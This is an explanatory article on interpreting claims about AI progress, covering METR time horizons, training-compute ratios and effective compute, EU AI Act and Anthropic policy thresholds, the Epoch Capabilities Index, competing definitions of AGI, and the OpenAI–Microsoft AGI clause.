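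METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers messier work than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

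### What "twice the horizon" means

Minutes form a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is twice another's. If the slope β stays the same, doubling the horizon h multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^β. For an agent like Finch, with a slope of 1, the odds double. Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.6, and at that slope the odds would be multiplied by only 1.5. The success rate on a task the model used to complete 50% of the time would rise to 60%, which is a real improvement, but few people would call the model "twice as capable".

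Equal multiples of human time don't always represent equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian used the models' successes and failures to estimate how hard each task was for them, then compared those estimates with the human times. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their direct estimates of the models' ability, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's chart, so the chart may track ability at software tasks well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

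Doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can hand over to an agent. According to the January list, a better agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to sort out. METR also doesn't count every long job as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In METR's long tasks, each step depends on the ones before, as in finding a chain of bugs in a complex program.

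METR's evidence suggests that, on self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time at a task length of at least sixteen hours. That length is the time a skilled newcomer would need, and it is based mostly on estimates. "It can do sixteen hours of work" leaves out the success rate, the kind of task and the fact that the hours are a newcomer's. A manager who heard only that version might give the model two days of an experienced employee's work, which METR has not tested.

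## "Three times the compute" and other comparisons with earlier systems

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, which is a more consistent unit than METR's human hours. "Three times the compute" is therefore a meaningful ratio, but readers can't tell from it what the company counted or how much the extra compute improved the model.

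### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

> C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads in training. To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number it uses.

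Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. A successor with three times the compute takes 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer can reach that total in several ways.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| More text | 70 billion | 45 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
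| More parameters | 210 billion | 15 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Some of each | 121 billion | 26 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

"Three times the compute" describes all of these successors equally well, but they would be quite different products. The model with 210 billion parameters needs about three times as much computation as the original for every word it writes, while the one trained on 45 trillion tokens needs no more than the original.

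### What the count includes

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining). They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to favour what worked. If reinforcement learning took a tenth of the original model's training compute, a company that triples it and leaves pretraining alone increases the total by only 20%, but can truthfully advertise three times the reinforcement-learning compute. The company can also let the finished model reason three times as long before answering, which triples the compute per answer but does not change the training compute.

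A distilled model learns partly by imitating a larger one, and its compute count may also leave out the compute used to train that larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) excluded distilled models from their main analysis of training compute in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for this reason. They add that companies often don't disclose which models they distilled, and that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

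The meaning of "three times the compute" also depends on numerical precision. Many chips do about twice as many operations per second when they store numbers in 8 bits instead of the more precise 16. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can therefore triple the number of operations with only 1.5 times the chip time. The company might call this three times the compute, even though its bill rose by only half.

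Finally, somebody has to do the counting. Developers know their own figures, but they don't always publish them, and outsiders then have to estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex with two approaches, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware. The hardware calculation is roughly

> C = chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

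On 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed in practice, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 18 days to train. An outsider who knew everything except the 40%, and guessed 30% to 50%, would estimate the compute at between 4.7 × 10²⁴ and 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders usually have to guess the number of chips and the training time as well. If the estimates for two models could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 12 when the estimated ratio is three.

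### What tripling buys

Compute is an input to training, and tripling it lowers a language model's loss only slightly. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and it falls along a fairly regular curve towards a floor as developers add compute. In a common form of this scaling law, the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor, is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the compute. If α is 0.05, tripling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 3^(−0.05), or 0.947, which is a cut of about 5%. Halving the reducible loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

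A 5% cut in loss may still be valuable, because small improvements in prediction can make a clear difference to what a model can do. Ho and colleagues give a way to estimate that difference. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, then compared models that Meta had trained in different sizes with the same methods and data. On average, the score rose by 0.168 units for every unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Tripling compute adds 1.1 to that logarithm, and so about 0.18 units to the score. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so tripling compute and changing nothing else was worth about four months of progress. The slope differed among Meta's three model families, which gives a range of roughly three to five months. The calculation assumes that capability rises with compute at the same rate in the leading models as in Meta's.

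A newer model can also be better with less training compute, so ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimated from outside the company that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at a high reasoning setting. That gap is as large as a year of progress at the frontier.

### Effective compute

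Researchers use effective compute to account for better methods as well as more arithmetic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in performance equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. If a developer doubles the number of operations and also finds a method that needs only a third as many for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. Nobody has trained the model with the old method and six times the operations, so researchers have to infer how it would have performed.

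Ho and colleagues infer it with the equation

> capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the benefit from more compute and b the quality of the methods. They first estimated k from Meta's models, then calculated b for every model whose compute they knew, and then measured how fast b rose at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k gives the increase in log(compute) that would have had the same effect, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. By this estimate, a developer needs a sixth as much compute each year to reach a given capability.

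Published estimates of this gain range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, and the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* alone vary widely.

| How Ho and colleagues estimated it | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| k from Meta's LLaMA models | 5 times |
| k from LLaMA 2 | 4 times |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times |
| k averaged over the three families | 6 times |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7 times |
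| Later models that match earlier ones with less compute | 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 |

The results vary so much because k is in the denominator of an exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a gain of 4.5 times, and a k of 0.12 gives 12 times. Ho and colleagues trusted the LLaMA 3.1 result less than the others but had no strong reason to drop it. The estimate from all models is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them includes some of the effect of better methods in the effect of compute.

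There may also be no single rate, because the saving can depend on the size of the training run. For example, an invention might make no difference at 10¹⁸ operations but have an advantage that grows tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. It would then reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10²¹ operations and by a factor of 100 at 10²⁴. A university group measuring at the smaller of these scales and a large company measuring at the larger could both be correct and still differ by a factor of ten.

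The savings from real inventions appear to depend somewhat on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which charts effective compute relative to 2014, warns that older designs can be more efficient than the transformer, the design behind current language models, when the amount of compute is small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a new balance between the size of a model and the amount of text used to train it. At 2023 levels of compute, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that the paper reconstructs, and both save more at larger scales.

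The 88% is a share of the logarithm of the total saving, so it understates how much the two changes contributed. If better methods had saved a total factor of 10,000, these two would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else for a factor of 3. The 88% figure depends on extrapolating from smaller training runs, and the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use as the reference. So the claim that "methods improve sixfold every year" can be checked only if it specifies a scale and a reference method, and a small laboratory may gain much less than sixfold.

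### Ratios as thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. Its provider then has extra duties, including evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattacks. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. In the example above, the original 70-billion-parameter model is below the threshold and every version of its successor is above it.

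The European Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. It says it uses compute because nobody could write a precise list of the capabilities a model must have, and because providers can estimate compute fairly easily. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train.

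Using compute this way is reasonable, because the threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. But a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful as methods improve. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take only 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later, well under the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a model itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the example, this would lower the limit from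 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², a factor of about 60.

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. A developer could triple the compute used to train its model and still legally have the same model, while a customer who added 40% would have a new one. The rule therefore determines who is responsible for a model but doesn't measure how much the model has changed.

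Anthropic used a ratio of effective compute instead. Under its policy effective May 2025, the company ran quick checks on new models and did a full assessment of dangerous capabilities only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that standard if it had at least four times the effective compute, judged by automated tests in areas such as coding and science, or if six months of improvements made after pretraining had accumulated. Anthropic measured those improvements in months because it had no way to convert them into compute. It said that how to measure effective compute was an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric.

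An earlier version of the policy required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) concedes that the tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes the fourfold trigger. The version that took effect on 8 July requires risk reports every three to six months, plus a separate analysis whenever the company releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The old trigger was hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic chose the tests and did the conversion, but they could at least ask for the ratio. The new policy gives no number, so they have to ask what "significantly" means. The regular reports partly make up for this, since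 a model can't go unexamined for long merely because the company considers it a small step.

The new policy does use effective compute to explain another comparison. One of its thresholds involves AI progress at double the normal rate, which the policy now defines as two years of progress in one year. Readers could have taken an earlier wording to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. If compute and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year, whereas doubling the multiple would give 18. A claim that AI is progressing "twice as fast" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says whether the progress adds or multiplies.

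### One scale from many benchmarks

To compare rates of progress over several years, researchers need a scale that stays useful longer than a single benchmark. Epoch AI's attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to results that Epoch keeps updating. The main obstacle is that most models were never tested on the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. But if one model was tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one, researchers can compare them through a third model that was tested on both.

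The connection comes from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This adds a slope to the Rasch model because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. It does not use the models' release dates or how much compute they took.

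Epoch's own example compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The scores determine only the gaps between capabilities and difficulties, and only up to a choice of unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change C − D or any predicted score. Multiplying them all by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 would also leave the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, and set that benchmark's slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

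On the public index, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 167, which is 33% higher. That percentage is meaningless because it depends on the values Epoch chose for its two reference models. If Epoch had set them at 30 and 50 instead, the scores would be 26 and 67, and Astra's would be 2.6 times GPT-4's. Percentages already differ between the two published scales, with GPT-5's score 66% above GPT-4's in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and 19% above it on the public index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

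The two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no margin of error on the index because Epoch defines their scores. Every other model's margin of error is the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

### "90% faster"

A comparison of speeds is a ratio of differences, so it doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is or how large its unit is. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores of the leading models, and the best fit had the first line end in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. Epoch later estimated the acceleration at about 90%, using data up to December 2025.

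The change of pace may not be real. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, and it reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. The acceleration they measured in the actual data also fell just short of the factor of two they had set for a detection. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. METR's time horizons also began doubling faster in 2024, by a factor of about 1.75, which makes a false alarm less likely. The two measures overlap, though, since both follow many of the same models and lean towards tasks that a computer can score.

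Even a real change in the line shows a change in the pace of progress only if a 10-point step means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Epoch says in its FAQ that in theory it does, and the formula makes this precise. On a benchmark with slope α, a 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success by e^(10α), whatever its starting score. That factor is 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

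But this holds because the formula assumes an S-shaped curve of one particular form. Suppose three leading models, released a year apart, score 120, 130 and 150, so that progress doubles in the second year. If the scale above 130 is compressed to half its length, the scores become 120, 130 and 140, and the acceleration disappears. Results from a benchmark that only models above 130 can begin to solve fit both scales equally well, because doubling the benchmark's slope on the compressed scale restores the same predictions. Evidence that the acceleration is real has to come from benchmarks that were informative both before and after the supposed change, and from the exact shape of their curves. A benchmark like WeirdML helps because a model has to gain about 35 points on the scale to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

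The order of the results can't settle the matter either. In Epoch's example, a model at 140 finds ARC-AGI harder than WeirdML, while a model at 150 finds it easier. Michell's test allows each set of tasks only one easiness number, which rules out this reversal, so even results that fitted Epoch's formula perfectly would fail the test. Epoch could reply that predicting scores is what matters. The formula does this fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

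Models can still differ in which kinds of ability they are strongest at. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. These differences matter for the acceleration because every model that set a new record on the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model like o1. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If reasoning models improved mainly in those areas, the index would have accelerated more than general ability did.

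The weights are partly arbitrary too, because the program treats each benchmark as one item. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would count it twice. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use the answers to individual questions, but these aren't published for many benchmarks.

At its most defensible, the claim is that the leading models' scores on this collection of benchmarks, converted by this formula, rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024. That is informative because the converted scores have predicted other results reasonably well, including METR's time horizons. It doesn't follow that models became useful, or took over work, twice as fast. According to Epoch's FAQ, when the index began, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress in points was therefore exponential progress in hours, so progress measured in hours was accelerating all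 along.

Comparisons also have to stay within one version of the index. Epoch refits the whole model when new results arrive, so a system's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A reader commenting on the forum post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* asked how Epoch would re-base the scale. The reader also objected that the index left out models from before 2023, which could have shown whether the method still works when a generation of benchmarks becomes too easy. Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores look like Epoch's but are not directly comparable with them.

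*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another forum post, draws lines for several levels of human performance on the same chart as the models, but acknowledges that using a single axis for both is open to objection. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value suits both. The post's alternative gives every test-taker four abilities. A model can then be above a person on one ability and below them on another, so whether it is above the human line depends on which ability is meant.

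## "Human-level" with no task named: definitions of AGI and policy thresholds

If a model beats people at one ability and loses to them at another, whether it is "human-level" depends on the rule for combining the two. People who call a system human-level without naming a task rarely state that rule. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and researchers who agree about every test score can still disagree about whether AGI exists.

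### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's summary of the essay for the University of California, they look for breadth (ability in several domains) and depth (strong performance within each).

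Their argument is mainly about consistency. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, so the same behaviour should count as evidence in a machine. We also shouldn't disqualify a machine for limitations we accept in people. Nobody knows everything, and everybody sometimes misremembers things and states them confidently. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

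Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers and hold that models have reached the lower two. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which models had not made, though hardly any people have either. Chen and colleagues don't offer a cutoff, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as conceding that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

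Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that high scores are not general intelligence. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies can train models on similar material, and that the models then do worse in settings that differ only modestly from the test. Their deeper objection is that different processes can produce the same answer. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, but a test that scored only verdicts would have missed that people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while the models stayed confident.

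The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point about construct validity in the comments at Daily Nous. He argues that a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Whether answers came from a human brain or a program is therefore relevant evidence, and considering it is not prejudice.

Both objections have limits. Nobody can have trained Claude on a leaked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so the proof announced in November 2026 is hard to dismiss as a gamed benchmark, though it gives little evidence about reliability on everyday tasks. Anyone who accepts Maudlin's argument in full can't use test scores alone to settle whether a machine has human-level intelligence, or is intelligent at all.

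Part of the dispute is about how much one missing ability matters, not about hidden processes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories and describes such a system as "functionally impaired" by a form of amnesia. A commenter at Daily Nous also compares language models to patients with memory disorders, but doesn't think the disorder stops a patient from being generally intelligent. Both agree that GPT-5's memory is bad, so testing it again wouldn't settle the disagreement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the essay, criticizes some of its details but objects more to the question it addresses.

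### Musk, LeCun and "superintelligence"

On 22 November 2026, Elon Musk replied to a post about the Riemann Hypothesis by announcing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post, although he had credited the proof to superintelligence a day earlier. Yann LeCun answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions (level-5 autonomy), whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. He added that robots couldn't come close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do. According to NDTV, other users objected that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars were already carrying customers.

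Musk judged AI by its best result, while LeCun judged it by some of its worst. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Under that definition, one proof is far too little to support Musk's claim. LeCun's examples don't settle the matter either, because "virtually all" allows exceptions and a robot's clumsiness is partly physical. His better point is that AI needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive. Car companies have billions of hours of driving data, and a system that needs so much practice may be weak at learning, a cognitive ability that matters in many domains.

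### One profile under several rules

Suppose researchers test a system on ten abilities and compare it with a large sample of people. It is at the 99th percentile on eight abilities and at the 10th on the other two. Its average percentile is

> (8 × 99 + 2 × 10) ÷ 10 = 81.2

The system's lowest score is the 10th percentile, and it beats the median person on 80% of the abilities. A company could cite these ten scores to announce that the system is well above human level, and a critic could cite the same scores to reply that it is worse than nine people in ten at two basic things.

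Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts such rules on a single scale, using the generalised mean of the scores s₁ to sₙ:

> Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average, so a strength fully offsets an equal weakness. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more. The formula gives the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5's scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

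| Rule | GPT-5, per Fourati | The invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 58 | 81 |
| Geometric mean | 16 | 63 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 36 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 10 |

The GPT-5 column depends heavily on one number. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive value. If the replacement had been 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would have been about 39. And if GPT-5 had really scored 30% on memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen by three points and its geometric mean to about 55. (The averages in the invented system's column are questionable too, since percentiles are ordinal.)

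Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, and supports this by noting that GPT-5 scores close to that, 10% to 18%, on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because the two scores are percentages of different things, so a match could easily be a coincidence. A better argument for a low p is that many jobs require several abilities at once, and a failure in one can ruin the result. But how often that happens depends on the job, so no single p can be right for all of them.

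### What the definitions do with it

The best-known definitions differ in how they combine abilities and in which people they use for comparison.

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a ladder of levels. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, a "competent" system has to reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and the next level the 99th. Every system is classed as either narrow or general, and a general system has to meet the threshold on most cognitive tasks. A table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places the chess computer Deep Blue at the 99th-percentile level for narrow systems and lists even "competent" AGI as not yet achieved. Suppose the invented system's percentiles were for skilled adults and each of its ten abilities covered a tenth of the tasks. It would reach the 99th-percentile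 level if eight tasks in ten count as "most", but if "most" means nine in ten, its two weak abilities would put it three levels lower, below "competent".

Google DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), no longer uses levels. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues list ten cognitive faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and give people and AI systems the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms. They don't add up the ten results, but they write that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

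So far this is a plan for measuring. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems. They say good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They also criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score models on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. GPT-4 got 27 points and GPT-5 got 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for memory storage.

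The score under this definition is an average, so GPT-5's mathematics helps to make up for its missing memory. But a system counts as AGI only at 100%, which requires full marks in every area. A headline that GPT-5 is "57% of the way to AGI" mixes these two rules, and the last few points might be much harder to get than the first 57. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. They also concede that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%, even though the definition uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard.

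The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No person could meet that standard, since nobody is better than most good lawyers, accountants and programmers at all three jobs. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. A large part of the 24-year gap between that forecast and the claim that AGI arrived in 2026 may come from the definition rather than from disagreement about the speed of progress.

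| Definition | People used for comparison | How abilities combine | Verdict on the invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Individual humans | Overall judgement, with no exact cutoff | Probably AGI |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Skilled adults | Minimum performance on most tasks sets the level | 99th-percentile level if eight tasks in ten count as "most" |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with upper secondary education | No total, but one lagging faculty is enough to fail | Not as general as people |
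| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Average for the score, full marks everywhere for AGI | High score, not AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professionals | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Not AGI if one such occupation needs a weak ability |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans at work | "Most economically valuable work" | Depends on how much of that work needs the weak abilities |

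### Uneven machines and uneven people

Researchers often call the abilities of current AI systems "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes these systems' failures as local and hard to predict, since rewording a request slightly can turn a good answer into a bad one. Some critics conclude that there is no single human level for such systems to reach.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that people can often compensate for a weakness, as when a student who gets a D works harder for the next exam. AI systems fail in ways that people don't expect, so our intuitions about how success at one task carries over to another are unreliable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, relied on such an intuition in Exame's *Claude resolveu um grande desafio matemático* (2026). He argued that AI research is intellectually much less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models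 should be able to automate it completely. That would be a fair guess about a person, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two AI research projects and still chose poor methods. Those agents ran on an earlier model, so their results don't refute Wang, but they show that the order of difficulty can differ between people and machines.

The usual reply is that people are uneven too. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* suggests that AI looks uneven because we have made ourselves the standard. People are also lopsided, with highly adaptable reasoning but a limited store of facts. Yet schools and employers routinely rank people despite this, and intelligence tests reduce a person to one number.

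Ranking people works tolerably well because their abilities tend to go together. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, everyone would have the same percentile on all ten, and every sensible rule would put people in the same order. Real correlations are lower, so the choice of rule makes some difference. Suppose that scores on each ability follow a bell curve and that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. The invented system's place among people would then be:

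| Rule for ranking | People the system outranks |
|---|---|
| Average percentile | about 92% |
| Number of abilities above the median | about 73% |
| Weakest ability | about 40% |

So the reply is right that an uneven profile doesn't prevent a ranking, but the system could rank as outstanding or slightly below average, depending on the rule. Few people have such uneven profiles, so the rule matters less when an employer compares two applicants than when a company compares its model with "humans".

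Under the same assumptions, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten abilities, which also counts against the strictest definitions. If the abilities were unrelated, it would be about one in a thousand. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on every faculty as matching at least half of their sample. That is correct for each faculty separately, but few people would be above the median on all of them. This supports Chen and colleagues' complaint that critics ask more of machines than of humans. If most humans would fail a "human-level" standard, it needs another name, or at least an explanation.

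### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a good deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a condition in the two companies' partnership under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which does not specify which humans, how to value the work, or who decides.

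According to press reports from December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profits are much easier to check than intelligence, although the companies would still have had to agree on how much a system was able to earn. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

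In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Scientific American asked how such a panel would decide. The question is fair because, as the invented system shows, experts could accept the same test results and still disagree about how to combine them, and billions of dollars would depend on their vote.

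The panel no longer appears to have anything to decide. In February 2026, the companies still said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft also keeps a now non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and so does Directions on Microsoft (2026). This is an inference, because the announcement doesn't mention the panel and the contract isn't public. The published terms do, however, replace the verdict on AGI with dates and a cap on payments, which the companies can check without expert judgment.

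### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has a capability threshold of this general kind. It is met when AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. Whoever applies it still has to choose which output to count as progress and estimate how fast that output would have grown without AI.

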